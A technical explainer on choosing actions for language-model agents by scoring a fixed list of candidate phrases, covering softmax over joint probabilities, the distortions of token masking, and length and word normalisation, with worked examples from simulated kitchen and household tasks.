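# Choosing actions for language-model agents by scoring a fixed set of candidates under partial observability

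## What an action-scoring agent does and what it can see

Likelihood scoring is a way to choose actions for an agent controlled by a language model. A programmer supplies a finite list of actions, called the candidate set, and writes a short action phrase for each, such as "pick up the tomato". At every step, the model assigns each phrase a probability as a continuation of a text describing the situation, and the agent uses these probabilities to choose an action. The model never writes instructions itself, so the agent can only attempt actions on the list.

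*True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such decision in a simulated kitchen. The agent has empty hands and must serve a bowl of chopped tomato. It can see a tomato on a table but not the bowl. It can choose from five phrases: "pick up the tomato", "take the bowl", "walk to the cutting board", "serve nothing" and "chop nothing". The text before the phrase, called the observation prompt, lists the cutting board, the tomato and the empty hands, then gives the task and ends with "you should first". The prompt mentions a bowl only in the task description.

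The experiment used LLaMA-7B, which, after correcting for phrase length, assigned a probability of 49.6% to picking up the tomato, 33.6% to taking the bowl, 16.6% to walking to the cutting board, and almost no probability to the other two actions. Picking up the tomato is the right choice because the bowl is no use until there is something chopped to put in it. An agent that samples its action from these probabilities therefore starts correctly about half the time. LLaMA-7B dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models, so these results illustrate the mechanism but are little evidence of how well a model from late 2026 would choose.

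### Tokens and policies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. LLaMA-7B treats "pick" as one token but splits "tomato" into "tom" and "ato", and "chop" into "ch" and "op". Given any text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, it selects a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the computation.

In the kitchen example, Tan and colleagues report next-token probabilities of 14.8% for "take", 13.7% for "pick", 4.7% for "serve", 0.5% for "ch" and 0.06% for "walk", which sum to about 34%. If the model wrote freely, it would therefore start with some other token about two times in three. That token might begin a harmless synonym or something the kitchen has no command for.

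A policy assigns a probability to each action in a given situation, usually written π(a | situation). It differs from the next-token distribution because it covers a handful of actions rather than a whole vocabulary, and an action phrase normally takes several tokens. Likelihood scoring builds a policy by combining the token probabilities within each phrase and then comparing the phrases.

### Acting on part of the state

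The standard description of the agent's problem is the partially observable Markov decision process. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, use it as their general definition of an environment for language-model agents, and Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, add an explicit goal. The parts are these:

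- The state sₜ is the full condition of the environment at step t. In the kitchen it comprises the position of the agent and of every object, and whether each ingredient is chopped.
- The observation oₜ is what the agent receives. It depends on the state but leaves some of it out.
- The action aₜ comes from a set A. The environment then moves to a new state with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).
- The goal g is a description of the task in words.
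- The reward rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ, g) is a number that measures success at that goal.

The agent aims to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Under partial observability, the latest observation is not enough to act on, because two different states can produce the same observation and call for different actions. This happens in a second kitchen task, making a tomato and lettuce salad. Late in the task, the agent has chopped both vegetables and picked up a bowl. The prompt then lists two cutting boards and a bowl in hand. It mentions the vegetables only in the task description, without their current location or whether they have been chopped. The prompt would be the same if the agent had picked up the bowl first and chopped nothing. Only the past distinguishes the two states, so in general the policy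 has to depend on the history hₜ = (o₀, a₀, r₀, …, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, oₜ), and we write π(aₜ | hₜ, g).

What the agent needs from its history is a belief: a probability for each possible state, given everything it has seen and done. Suppose a bowl is equally likely to be in either of two cupboards. The agent opens the left one, finds it empty and closes it again. The room looks exactly as it did before, yet the belief has moved from even odds to certainty about the right-hand cupboard. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, give the update in two steps. The agent first works out how its action may have changed each possible state:

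b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

It then multiplies each result by the probability of the new observation in that state, Z(o | s′, a), and rescales the results to sum to 1. (Their T is the transition probability P above.) Classical theory shows that this belief contains all the information in the history that is relevant to choosing well.

A language model receives text and performs no such update explicitly. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that the model can assign different action probabilities after two histories that imply the same belief, because their wording or order differs. The designer also chooses how much history to include in the text. Carta and colleagues include the last three observations and the last two actions as a short-term memory. The kitchen prompts that Tan and colleagues print contain only the current observation and the task. Their agent nonetheless completed the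 tomato and lettuce salad in every test episode after training, probably because an agent can treat a bowl in hand as a sign that the chopping is done, as long as it always chops before fetching the bowl.

### Three ways to get an executable action

There are three common ways to turn a language model's token probabilities into commands that an environment accepts.

One is to let the model write and then map its text to the nearest allowed action. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, did this for household tasks such as "make breakfast". The prompt opens with a worked example, taken from whichever of 204 annotated tasks has the most similar name. The language model writes several versions of the next step. A second, smaller model turns each version, and each of the 47,522 steps that the environment allows, into a vector that represents its meaning.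 The program compares vectors by cosine similarity:

C(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The similarity is close to 1 when two phrases mean nearly the same thing. The method adds a weighted term for how probable the model's own wording was, takes the allowed step with the highest total, and puts that step into the prompt in place of the model's wording. Later steps therefore build on actions that the environment recognises. If no allowed step scores above a threshold, the plan ends.

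With GPT-3, the share of plans that the environment could execute rose from 8% to 73%. Without the mapping, the rest of the procedure reached only 36%. But the share of plans that human judges called correct fell from 78% to 66%, and with Codex, a model trained on code, that share fell from 65% to 55%. The standard errors run from five to eight points, so either drop alone could be chance, but both go the same way, and Huang and colleagues found causes when they read the plans. The mapping handled compound steps badly ("brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste"), and some plans stopped too early because the simulator had no action close enough to what the task required. The method also planned from the name of the task and used no observations.

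Another way is to attach a new output layer with one unit per action. A single pass through the model then gives the whole policy, which takes little compute, but the new units have to be trained from scratch. When Carta and colleagues added such a layer to Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters, it needed about 250,000 steps of experience to outperform networks with no language pretraining. They suspect that the model's last layers had organised information for predicting words, and that the action units first had to learn to use it. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language*, reduce this problem by setting the initial weights so that choosing an action is at first about as probable as writing its description. When the description is a single token, they copy that token's weights.

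The remaining way is likelihood scoring, which needs a list of action phrases and access to the model's token probabilities. It needs no mapping or new layer and can run before any training. However, the model has to evaluate every phrase at every step. The added computation hardly matters for five phrases but would be prohibitive for the 47,522 household steps. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, could compute the vectors for all of those steps once, in advance.

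### Listed, valid, natural and useful

Four properties of an action are easily confused. An action can be in the candidate set. It can be valid, meaning that the environment will execute it in the current state, whether or not it helps. Its phrase can be contextually appropriate, meaning that it continues the prompt naturally. And it can advance the task. Tan and colleagues call every listed action "valid", which conflates the first two properties, but their examples show that all four are distinct. The percentages below are for LLaMA-7B, after the correction for length.

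| Situation | Action phrase | In the set | Valid now | Natural, by the model's probability | Advances the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty hands, whole tomato on the table | "pick up the tomato" | yes | yes | 49.6%, highest of five | yes |
| The same | "chop nothing" | yes | no, there is nothing to chop | 0.02%, lowest of five | no |
| Whole tomato in hand | "serve the dish" | yes | yes | 16.9%, second of five | no, it incurs a penalty |
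| Tomato and lettuce both chopped, hands empty | "take the empty bowl" | yes | yes | 7.0%, sixth of eight | yes |

Restricting the agent to a candidate set guarantees only the first property. Validity depends on the rules of the environment, and some methods compute a separate estimate of it, called an affordance estimate. The language model's probability mostly measures naturalness, which is a useful guide only where ordinary text about cooking describes sensible cooking. For example, "serve the dish" is a natural continuation of a prompt about serving a dish, even while the tomato is still whole.

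In more recent models too, the probability of an action can differ from its worth. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied three open models, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, as they moved around a small grid and saw only the four neighbouring cells. The models wrote their moves instead of scoring a list. The researchers fitted a probe, a simple linear readout of a model's activations, to predict how far each move would leave the agent from the goal. In 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model, the model chose a worse move although the probe ranked the best move first. The opposite happened in fewer than 2%. The probe was trained on 1,200 maps labelled with the right answers, so its success does not show that the models "knew" the better move. But the activations did contain information about the better move that the models' choices in those states did not reflect.

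### The three test environments

Much of the detailed evidence on likelihood scoring comes from three simulated environments. Tan and colleagues used Overcooked, which simulates a kitchen on a grid, and VirtualHome, which simulates a furnished home. Carta and colleagues built BabyAI-Text, which replaces the symbolic observations of an earlier grid world with sentences.

| | Overcooked | VirtualHome | BabyAI-Text |
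|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 7×7 grid | four rooms | rooms of 8×8 tiles |
| What the agent sees | 5×5 square centred on itself | the current room only | 6×6 area in front of it |
| Action phrases | five or eight, by task | drawn from 10 or 17 actions, by task | six |
| Reward | +1 for the right dish, +0.2 for chopping a correct ingredient, −0.1 for a wrong delivery, −0.001 per time step | +1 on finishing the task | 1 − 0.9N/H on finishing at step N of at most H |
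| Step limit | 200 | 50 | H |

In Overcooked, each phrase stands for a macro-action, a short routine that may take several time steps. "Take the bowl" makes the agent walk to the bowl and pick it up. This works even when the bowl is out of view, because the agent knows the initial positions of all objects. The bowl in the opening example is therefore hidden only in the sense that the scene description doesn't mention it, and the routine can still find it. A wrong delivery sends the item back to where it started. The tomato and lettuce task also includes an onion as a distraction, which no recipe uses.

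VirtualHome has stricter conditions on what the agent can do. The agent must be close to an object to use it, so it has to walk to the television before turning it on. In the Food Preparation task, it finds a pancake and heats it in a microwave. In Entertainment, it carries chips and milk from the kitchen to the living room, turns on the television and sits on the sofa. An agent holding both items has no free hand for the television and must first put one down. The agent receives a reward only when it completes the whole task. Huang and colleagues used the same simulator with a far larger set of actions, so their results are not directly comparable with those of Tan and colleagues.

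The six commands of BabyAI-Text are "turn left", "turn right", "go forward", "pick up", "drop" and "toggle", which opens doors. All six stay in the candidate set at every step, whether or not they are useful. Observations follow a fixed pattern, such as stating that a yellow box is two steps left and one step forward. Tasks range from walking to a named object to unlocking a door, for which the agent must work out that it needs a key of the same colour. The wording of the commands gives almost no information about the goal. "Turn left" is equally plausible as text in front of a key or a wall, so the model has to choose mainly from the layout described in the prompt.

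## Computing a probability for each candidate action

Likelihood scoring turns a list of phrases into a policy by the same routine at every decision:

1. The program writes the observation prompt.
2. It appends each action phrase to its own copy of the prompt, so five candidates make five texts that differ only in their endings.
3. It runs the language model on each text and reads the log probability of every token in the phrase, ignoring the tokens of the prompt.
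4. It adds up the log probabilities within each phrase.
5. It applies a function called the softmax to the sums, which turns them into shares that total 1, and uses the shares to select an action.

Write x for the prompt and w₁, w₂, …, wₙ for the tokens of phrase aₖ. The joint probability of the phrase is the product of its token probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

P(aₖ | x) = P(w₁ | x) · P(w₂ | x, w₁) · … · P(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

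Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and it avoids numbers too small for the computer to store accurately. Tan and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B in a 16-bit number format that loses precision below about 0.00006, and one phrase in their first kitchen decision has a probability below that.

The softmax then gives the policy:

π(aₖ | x) = exp(log P(aₖ | x)) / Σⱼ exp(log P(aⱼ | x)) = P(aₖ | x) / Σⱼ P(aⱼ | x)

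The exponential undoes the logarithm, so the softmax simply divides each joint probability by the total for the set. The result is the conditional probability that the model would write phrase aₖ, given that it writes one of the listed phrases. The division preserves the ratio between any two phrases' probabilities.

This reading holds only if no phrase begins with another. If the list contains both "open the fridge" and "open the fridge door", any text that begins with the longer phrase also begins with the shorter one, so the shorter phrase's probability includes the longer one's. Ending every phrase with a full stop or a line break, and scoring it as one more token, removes the overlap.

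The softmax must also be applied to log probabilities, and the published descriptions are not always clear about this. Carta and colleagues describe the softmax in a figure caption as acting on the probabilities themselves, and the denominator of their formula contains a probability where a log probability belongs. The denominator looks like a misprint, because the shares would not sum to 1 if it were correct. Applying the softmax to raw probabilities would give a nearly uniform policy. In the kitchen decision below, all five shares would lie between 19.8% and 20.3%.

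### Joining the phrase to the prompt

The phrase has to read as a natural continuation of the prompt. Tan and colleagues end their prompts with words such as "you should" or "the next step is to", which a bare verb phrase can follow grammatically. SayCan, the system described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), used likelihood scoring to plan for a real kitchen robot. Its prompt is written as a conversation in which a user makes a request and the robot's answer starts with "I would: 1.", so that the description of a skill fits directly after the number.

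A stray space at the end of the prompt can distort the probabilities. Many tokenizers store the space before a word as part of that word's token, so a phrase that follows a stray space starts from a position that is rare in the model's training text. Its first token can then lose much of its probability for reasons unrelated to the action. One way to check for this is to tokenize the prompt alone and then together with the phrase, since the prompt's tokens should be the same both times. It is also easy to read the probabilities one place too late. The model's output at each token predicts the next one, so the probability of the phrase's first token, such as "pick", comes from the output at the last token of the prompt.

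### The first step of the tomato salad

In the kitchen decision that opened the report, the joint probability of "pick up the tomato" is

0.1373 × 0.7767 × 0.7282 × 0.2854 × 0.9887 ≈ 0.0219

or 2.19%. The same calculation for the other two phrases that matter gives:

| Action phrase | Token probabilities | Joint probability | Sum of natural logs | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up the tomato" | 0.1373, 0.7767, 0.7282, 0.2854, 0.9887 | 2.19% | −3.82 | 55.24% |
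| "take the bowl" | 0.1481, 0.4869, 0.2465, 0.9972 | 1.77% | −4.03 | 44.66% |
| "walk to the cutting board" | 0.0006, 0.4228, 0.8996, 0.1579, 0.9656 | 0.0035% | −10.27 | 0.09% |

The remaining phrases, "serve nothing" and "chop nothing", both end in a word whose probability rounds to zero, and their shares are 0.01% and 0.00%. The five joint probabilities add up to about 3.97%. Dividing 2.19 by 3.97 gives the tomato its 55%, and dividing 1.77 by 3.97 gives the bowl its 45%. (The shares in the table are those that Tan and colleagues report. Recomputing them from the rounded token probabilities can change the last digit.)

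The tomato phrase leads the bowl phrase only slightly. "Take" is a more probable first token than "pick", but the tomato phrase moves ahead because "up the" is more probable after "pick" than "the" is after "take", and "tom" is then slightly more probable than "bow". The bowl phrase scores this well because the task description mentions the bowl, even though the scene description doesn't. Walking to the cutting board scores low almost entirely because its first token is improbable. These shares are raw, whereas the figures at the start of the report, which gave walking 16.6%, include a length correction that the next section explains.

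The five candidates together receive little of the model's probability. About 34% falls on tokens that could begin one of the five phrases, but only 4% falls on the complete phrases. For example, "Pick up the" has a probability of 7.8%, of which 5.6 points go to continuations other than "tom". At the next step, with the tomato in hand, the token probabilities that Tan and colleagues report imply a total of only 0.9% for the five candidates, yet the best candidate still has 58% of that total.

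A share of 55% therefore measures how probable picking up the tomato is relative to the other candidates, not the model's confidence that the action is right. Joint probabilities of 22% and 18% would have produced the same shares as 2.2% and 1.8%, and the shares would sum to 100% even if every candidate were bad. Some of the missing 96% probably lies on other wordings of the same actions, so not all of it belongs to different actions. Dividing by the total discards its size, so a program has to record the total separately to keep it.

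### Why masking tokens gives different probabilities

A designer can also let the model write the action itself and block every token that would produce a phrase not on the list. At each position, the program sets the probability of disallowed tokens to zero, rescales the others to sum to 1 and selects one. This method is called constrained decoding, and software that makes models produce valid database queries or other structured text relies on it. Like scoring, it guarantees a phrase from the list, but it gives the phrases different probabilities than scoring does.

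A constructed example shows how much the two can differ. An agent has three candidate actions of two tokens each: "open fridge", "open drawer" and "take cup". The model gives "open" a probability of 0.5, but after "open" it gives "fridge" and "drawer" only 0.01 each. It gives "take" 0.02 and, after "take", gives "cup" 0.9.

| Phrase | Joint probability | Share by scoring | Probability of all allowed tokens, at each position | Share by masking |
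|---|---|---|---|---|
| "open fridge" | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | 18% | 0.52, then 0.02 | 48% |
| "open drawer" | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | 18% | 0.52, then 0.02 | 48% |
| "take cup" | 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 | 64% | 0.52, then 0.9 | 4% |

Under masking, the first choice is between "open" and "take", and "open" wins 96% of the time (0.5 out of 0.52). By then it is too late for the low probabilities of "fridge" and "drawer" to count, because rescaling turns each 0.01 into 0.5. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the general formula. If Zₜ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at position t along the phrase, then

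P(aₖ | x, masking) = P(aₖ | x) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)

Scoring divides every phrase's probability by the same number. Masking divides the probability of "take cup" by 0.52 × 0.9 = 0.468 and that of "open fridge" by 0.52 × 0.02 = 0.0104, so the ratio of "open fridge" to "take cup" is 45 times higher than under scoring. In general, masking favours phrases that begin with probable tokens but continue with improbable ones.

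Masking would have a large effect in the real kitchen too. Each of the five phrases there has a different first token, so once the model has written that token, only one continuation is allowed at each position. As *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) points out, masking then produces the one permitted token however improbable it was, so the first token alone would determine the choice. From the probabilities that Tan and colleagues report, "take the bowl" would get 43.8%, "pick up the tomato" 40.6% and "serve nothing" 13.8%, compared with 0.01% for "serve nothing" under scoring. Masking would therefore rank the wrong action first, and the agent would choose "serve nothing" about one time in seven.

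*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to this distortion, and several groups have since analysed it. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. A model writes five binary digits, with all sequences equally probable, and the rules allow only 00000 or any sequence that begins with 1. Each of the 17 permitted sequences should therefore have a probability of 1/17. Masking instead gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because the first digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and 00000 is the only permitted sequence that begins with 0.

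To reproduce the model's own distribution over the permitted texts, the mask would also have to weight each allowed token by the probability that the model, continuing without constraints, would complete a permitted text. In the constructed example, that probability is 0.02 after "open" and 0.9 after "take". The weighted values are 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 for "open" and 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 for "take", so "take" again gets 64% of the total.

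Nobody can compute this forecast exactly for a grammar that permits millions of texts, so the research is mostly about approximating it. Park and colleagues refine an estimate from the failures of earlier samples, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the estimate can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes drawing many samples by masking and weighting each by its product of Z values, which cancels the division in the formula above. Özgü and colleagues train a small predictor on 1,000 free completions for each grammar. Measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, the predictor brought the distribution on average four to five times closer to the correct one than masking did. It took at most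 1.25 times as long as masking.

An agent with a short candidate set needs no such approximation, because it can compute the probability of every permitted phrase and add them up. Scoring whole phrases exactly preserves the model's own probability ratios between the permitted texts, which *AdapTrack* (2025) states is the aim of this line of research.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking cannot lower the probability of a correct answer compared with free writing, as long as the rules permit that answer and the prompt, the expected format and any preceding reasoning stay the same. This holds because each Z is at most 1, and dividing by it never lowers a probability. In their tests on eleven open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, masking matched or beat free writing under equal conditions. The constructed example is consistent with this result, since masking raises the probability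 of "take cup" from 1.8% to 3.8% and that of "open fridge" from 0.5% to 48%. However, it also reverses the order of the two actions. A policy depends on whether masking ranks the candidates as the model does, which is a separate question from whether it beats free writing.

### Taking the top action or sampling

The program can take the action with the largest share or sample an action in proportion to the shares. Taking the largest does not require the softmax, because dividing every value by the same total leaves their order unchanged. SayCan multiplies each skill's probability by an affordance estimate and chooses the skill with the largest product. It then adds that skill to the prompt as a completed step and scores all the skills again, repeating this until it chooses "done". Carta and colleagues, and Tan and colleagues, sample instead. Both groups train their agents on reward, so the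 agents need to try lower-ranked actions to discover whether any are better.

In the first step of the tomato salad, taking the top action is clearly better than sampling because it always picks up the tomato, while sampling goes for the bowl 45% of the time. The advantage is less clear two steps later. Before training, LLaMA-7B's top action when holding the tomato is to put it on the cutting board (57.7%). Once the uncut tomato is on the board, the top action is to pick it up again (38.3%), just ahead of chopping it (37.9%). If the kitchen lets the agent lift an uncut tomato off the board, an agent that always takes the top action will move it back and forth until the episode ends. An agent that samples will chop the tomato more than a third of the time it reaches this state, so it will soon move on.

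The loop occurs because the prompt describes only the current scene. After a full cycle, the prompt is the same as before, so the same action scores highest again. SayCan adds each completed step to its prompt, so the prompt never repeats exactly, though the model may still choose a bad action given the longer prompt.

An agent can raise the leading action's probability without excluding the rest by dividing the summed logs by a number below 1, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 would raise the tomato's probability in the first step from 55% to 60%.

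### The cost of scoring every phrase

Scoring a phrase is faster than generating it because all its tokens are known in advance. A single pass through the model gives all their probabilities, whereas generating five tokens takes five passes in succession. The computation adds up when there are many candidates, since each needs its own pass at every decision. Ahn and colleagues describe a set of 551 robot skills, and their algorithm scores each available skill before each step of a plan.

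Batching is usually the first way to speed up scoring. The program pads the texts to equal length and runs them through the model together, leaving the padding out of the sums. This uses the hardware better, but it doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, and a large batch needs a lot of memory.

Reusing the work done on the prompt saves more. In a model that reads from left to right, such as LLaMA, the internal results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the prompt produces the same results for every candidate. A program can compute these results once, store them in a key–value cache, and then process only the tokens of each phrase. The kitchen prompt is roughly 50 tokens long and the five phrases total 19 tokens, so reuse reduces the tokens processed per decision from about 5 × 50 + 19 = 269 to about 50 + 19 = 69. The saving grows with the length of the prompt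 and the number of candidates.

Candidates that begin with the same tokens can also share computation. In the tomato and lettuce task, "pick up the tomato", "pick up the lettuce" and "pick up the onion" have the same first three tokens, with the same probabilities. Storing the phrases as a tree that branches only where they differ reduces the total from 15 tokens to 9.

During training, Carta and colleagues ran 32 copies of their grid world in parallel, each with six commands, so each parallel step required 192 phrase evaluations. A main training run totaled 1.5 million steps across all the grid worlds, which required nine million phrase evaluations just to choose actions. They split the scoring among four copies of the language model and found that speed rose almost in proportion to the number of copies. The hardware requirements were considerable for a model of 780 million parameters. Each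 copy of the model occupied two 80-gigabyte graphics processors, and the experiments together took almost 19,000 processor-hours on that type of hardware.

Tan and colleagues fitted all their experiments onto a single 40-gigabyte processor, but they name the computation required as their method's major limitation. They put the full prompt in front of every phrase, which multiplied the computation and forced them to train on small batches. They write that training a small conventional network from scratch is far faster and takes far less computation than fine-tuning a language model in this way.

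## Correcting the scores for length and competing phrasings

The joint probability of a phrase measures how likely the model is to write it word for word, but an agent needs a measure of how well the action fits the situation, however it is worded. A suitable action can score too low because its phrase is long, since longer phrases tend to have lower joint probabilities, or because people describe it in many ways, which splits its probability among the descriptions. Corrections exist for both problems, but each can also make a correct ranking wrong.

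### Why long phrases lose

Every token multiplies the joint probability by a number below 1. If every token had a probability of 50%, a three-token phrase would have a probability of 12.5% and an eight-token phrase 0.4%, no matter how sensible the longer phrase was.

This happens late in the tomato and lettuce task. Both vegetables lie chopped on the cutting boards, and the agent is holding an empty bowl. It should put one of them in the bowl. Serving now would incur a penalty. Tan and colleagues report these probabilities for LLaMA-7B before training:

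| Action phrase | Tokens | Words | No correction | Divided by tokens | Divided by words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "serve the dish" | 4 | 3 | 89.67% | 13.23% | 11.43% |
| "put the lettuce in the bowl" | 8 | 6 | 4.68% | 18.44% | 17.80% |
| "put the tomato in the bowl" | 8 | 6 | 0.90% | 15.01% | 13.52% |
| "put the onion in the bowl" | 8 | 6 | 0.02% | 9.05% | 6.89% |
| "put the bowl on the first cutting board" | 9 | 8 | 1.99% | 18.89% | 22.85% |
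| "put the bowl on the second cutting board" | 9 | 8 | 0.85% | 17.19% | 20.55% |

Two other candidates share the rest. Without a correction, an agent that samples would serve the empty bowl nine times in ten. Yet the model is far more likely to begin with "put" (20.5%) than with "serve" (3.0%). The full "put" phrases end up less likely because they also name an object and a place, and each choice divides the probability further. "Serve the dish" has a joint probability of 0.37% over four tokens, and "put the lettuce in the bowl" has 0.02% over eight.

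The raw scores are accurate, since the model is about 19 times more likely to write "serve the dish". But part of that ratio reflects how much detail each phrase has to include, which has no bearing on what the agent should do.

A designer can avoid the problem by giving all actions phrases of similar length, as in the six commands that Carta and colleagues used. Tan and colleagues argue that this is difficult, and sometimes impossible, for richer sets of actions, so they correct the scores instead.

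### Dividing by tokens or by words

Token normalisation divides the log of the joint probability by Nₖ, the number of tokens in the phrase. Word normalisation divides it by Wₖ, the number of words:

token-normalised score = log P(aₖ | x) / Nₖ

word-normalised score = log P(aₖ | x) / Wₖ

The softmax then turns the divided values into a policy as before.

Tan and colleagues prefer to normalise by word count rather than token count because tokenizers split some words into several tokens. In their kitchen prompts, "ch" usually has a probability between 0 and 20%, but "op" then follows with a probability of 90% to 99%. The second token increases the token count while barely lowering the joint probability, so token normalisation favours phrases whose words are split. In one prompt, "chop the tomato" has a joint probability of 2.2% over five tokens, an average factor of 0.47 per token. If the tokenizer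 had stored "chop" and "tomato" whole, the same 2.2% would cover three tokens, with an average factor of 0.28. The phrase has three words either way, so word normalisation gives 0.28 in both cases.

*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), a study of grammar, compares verbs whose singular form takes two tokens and whose plural takes one. After the early stages of training, the singular's average log probability per token was always higher than the plural's, which also suggests that dividing by the number of tokens overcorrects for length.

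### Length acts as a separate temperature

Dividing a log probability by a number before the softmax is exactly what a temperature does. Under token normalisation,

π(aₖ | x) ∝ exp(log P(aₖ | x) / Nₖ) = P(aₖ | x)^(1/Nₖ)

Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) write the correction in this second form in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*. Each candidate has its own temperature, equal to its length, whereas an ordinary temperature is the same for the whole candidate set. Temperatures above 1 flatten a distribution, and five or eight flattens it a great deal. The division therefore weakens preferences that have nothing to do with length.

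In the first step of the tomato and lettuce task, "pick up the tomato" and "pick up the onion" differ only in the noun, and each has four words and five tokens. The raw policy gives them 73.79% and 10.58%, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Because the phrases are equally long, a pure correction for length would not change this ratio. But token normalisation takes its fifth root, about 1.5, and the two shares become 29.66% and 20.11%. Word normalisation takes the fourth root, about 1.6.

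Token normalisation shrinks the differences between candidates more when the phrases are longer. When the agent is holding the empty bowl, the model is about 300 times more likely to write that the lettuce goes in the bowl than that the onion does. Both phrases are eight tokens long, so normalisation takes the eighth root of 300, which leaves a ratio of about 2 to 1. The onion's probability rises from 0.02% to 9%.

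None of this matters to an agent that always takes the top action, since candidates of equal length keep their order. An agent that samples can undo most of the flattening by multiplying all the divided logs by a typical length for the set, L̄:

π(aₖ | x) ∝ P(aₖ | x)^(L̄/Nₖ)

A phrase of typical length then keeps its raw score. If all phrases have the same length, the correction disappears, as it should.

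The length correction can also be partial. In *CB-Agent*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) divide a phrase's log-probability by Nᵞ, where N is its number of tokens and γ lies between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full token normalisation). With γ = 0.8, for example, the log-probability of a five-token phrase is divided by 3.6 instead of 5. They tested Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, with an agent that also wrote out its reasoning between actions. When the agent selected actions by the length-adjusted score alone, it completed about 66%, 72% and 66% of 134 tasks. Adding a learned adjustment, fitted to the choices in two expert runs for each type of task, raised this to 77%, 78% and 81%. They did not test an agent without the length correction, so how much it contributed is unknown. The results do suggest that an adjustment learned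 from a few expert runs can correct errors that a fixed formula leaves.

### When the correction reverses a ranking

Where lengths differ, the correction can change the order of the candidates as well as the gaps between them. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the point in general terms, and the condition is simple. A longer phrase overtakes a shorter, more probable one when

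log P(long) / log P(short) < N(long) / N(short)

The same condition holds for words, with W in place of N.

The first step of the pancake task in VirtualHome meets this condition. The agent is in the kitchen, can see the pancake and the microwave, and should go to the pancake.

| Action phrase | Tokens | Words | No correction | Divided by tokens | Divided by words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reach for the pancake" | 6 | 4 | 80.76% | 37.56% | 34.36% |
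| "move to the microwave" | 6 | 4 | 16.37% | 28.79% | 23.05% |
| "walk to the living room" | 5 | 5 | 2.06% | 13.84% | 24.51% |
| "walk to the bathroom" | 5 | 4 | 0.54% | 10.61% | 9.84% |
| "walk to the bedroom" | 5 | 4 | 0.27% | 9.20% | 8.24% |

Word normalisation moves the living room ahead of the microwave, although the raw policy favours the microwave by about 8 to 1. The living room's log probability is roughly 1.21 times the microwave's (−11.5 against −9.5), but its word count is 1.25 times as large (5 against 4), so it scores higher per word. It ranks ahead only because "living room" is written as two words, while "bathroom" and "bedroom" are written as one. Spelled "livingroom", with the same joint probability, it would get about 15%.

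The flattening hurts the policy more here than the reversal does. The agent leaves the kitchen 3% of the time under the raw policy and 43% of the time under word normalisation. Multiplying the divided logs by 4, the length of most of these phrases, lowers the 43% to about 19% and brings the pancake's probability back up to 67%. The living room still ranks above the microwave, because applying the same temperature to every candidate cannot change their order.

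In the kitchen tasks, word normalisation sometimes ranks a wrong action above the right one. At one point the agent stands in front of a whole lettuce on the second cutting board and should chop it. The raw policy gives "chop the lettuce" 72.38% and "walk to the first cutting board" 1.93%. Word normalisation divides each action's score by its word count, three for chopping and six for walking, which puts walking first at 21.43% and chopping at 20.05%. Token normalisation still ranks chopping first.

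Tan and colleagues report the scores for all 16 decisions in the two salad tasks, together with the actions their trained agent takes. The untrained model's top action matches the trained agent's in seven decisions without a correction, seven with token normalisation and six with word normalisation. On this small sample, the corrections replace errors on long phrases with errors on short ones and do not improve the top choice.

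Both normalisations do improve the worst case. The raw policy gives the right action a probability below 3% in five of the 16 decisions, and only 0.11% in one of them. With either normalisation, the probability never falls below 7%. Agents trained with either one therefore try the right action fairly often, which is probably why they completed every test episode after training.

Another option is to divide by the number of characters, which depends neither on the tokenizer nor on where English puts its spaces. "Walk to the living room" has 23 characters and "move to the microwave" has 21, so the microwave would stay ahead. But dividing each log-probability by about 20 would flatten the distribution severely, and an agent that samples would have to rescale. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that characters often, but not always, worked better than tokens on tests of everyday reasoning.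 *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses no correction on one benchmark, characters on five, and the correction described below on three others.

### Phrases that compete with wordings outside the list

A good action can score low because of its length, or because other wordings of the same idea take probability from it. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) call the second effect surface form competition. Their paper, *Surface Form Competition*, gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible answer, but a language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which means nearly the same thing but is not on the list. Scoring counts only the listed wording, so it favours actions that have few other names.

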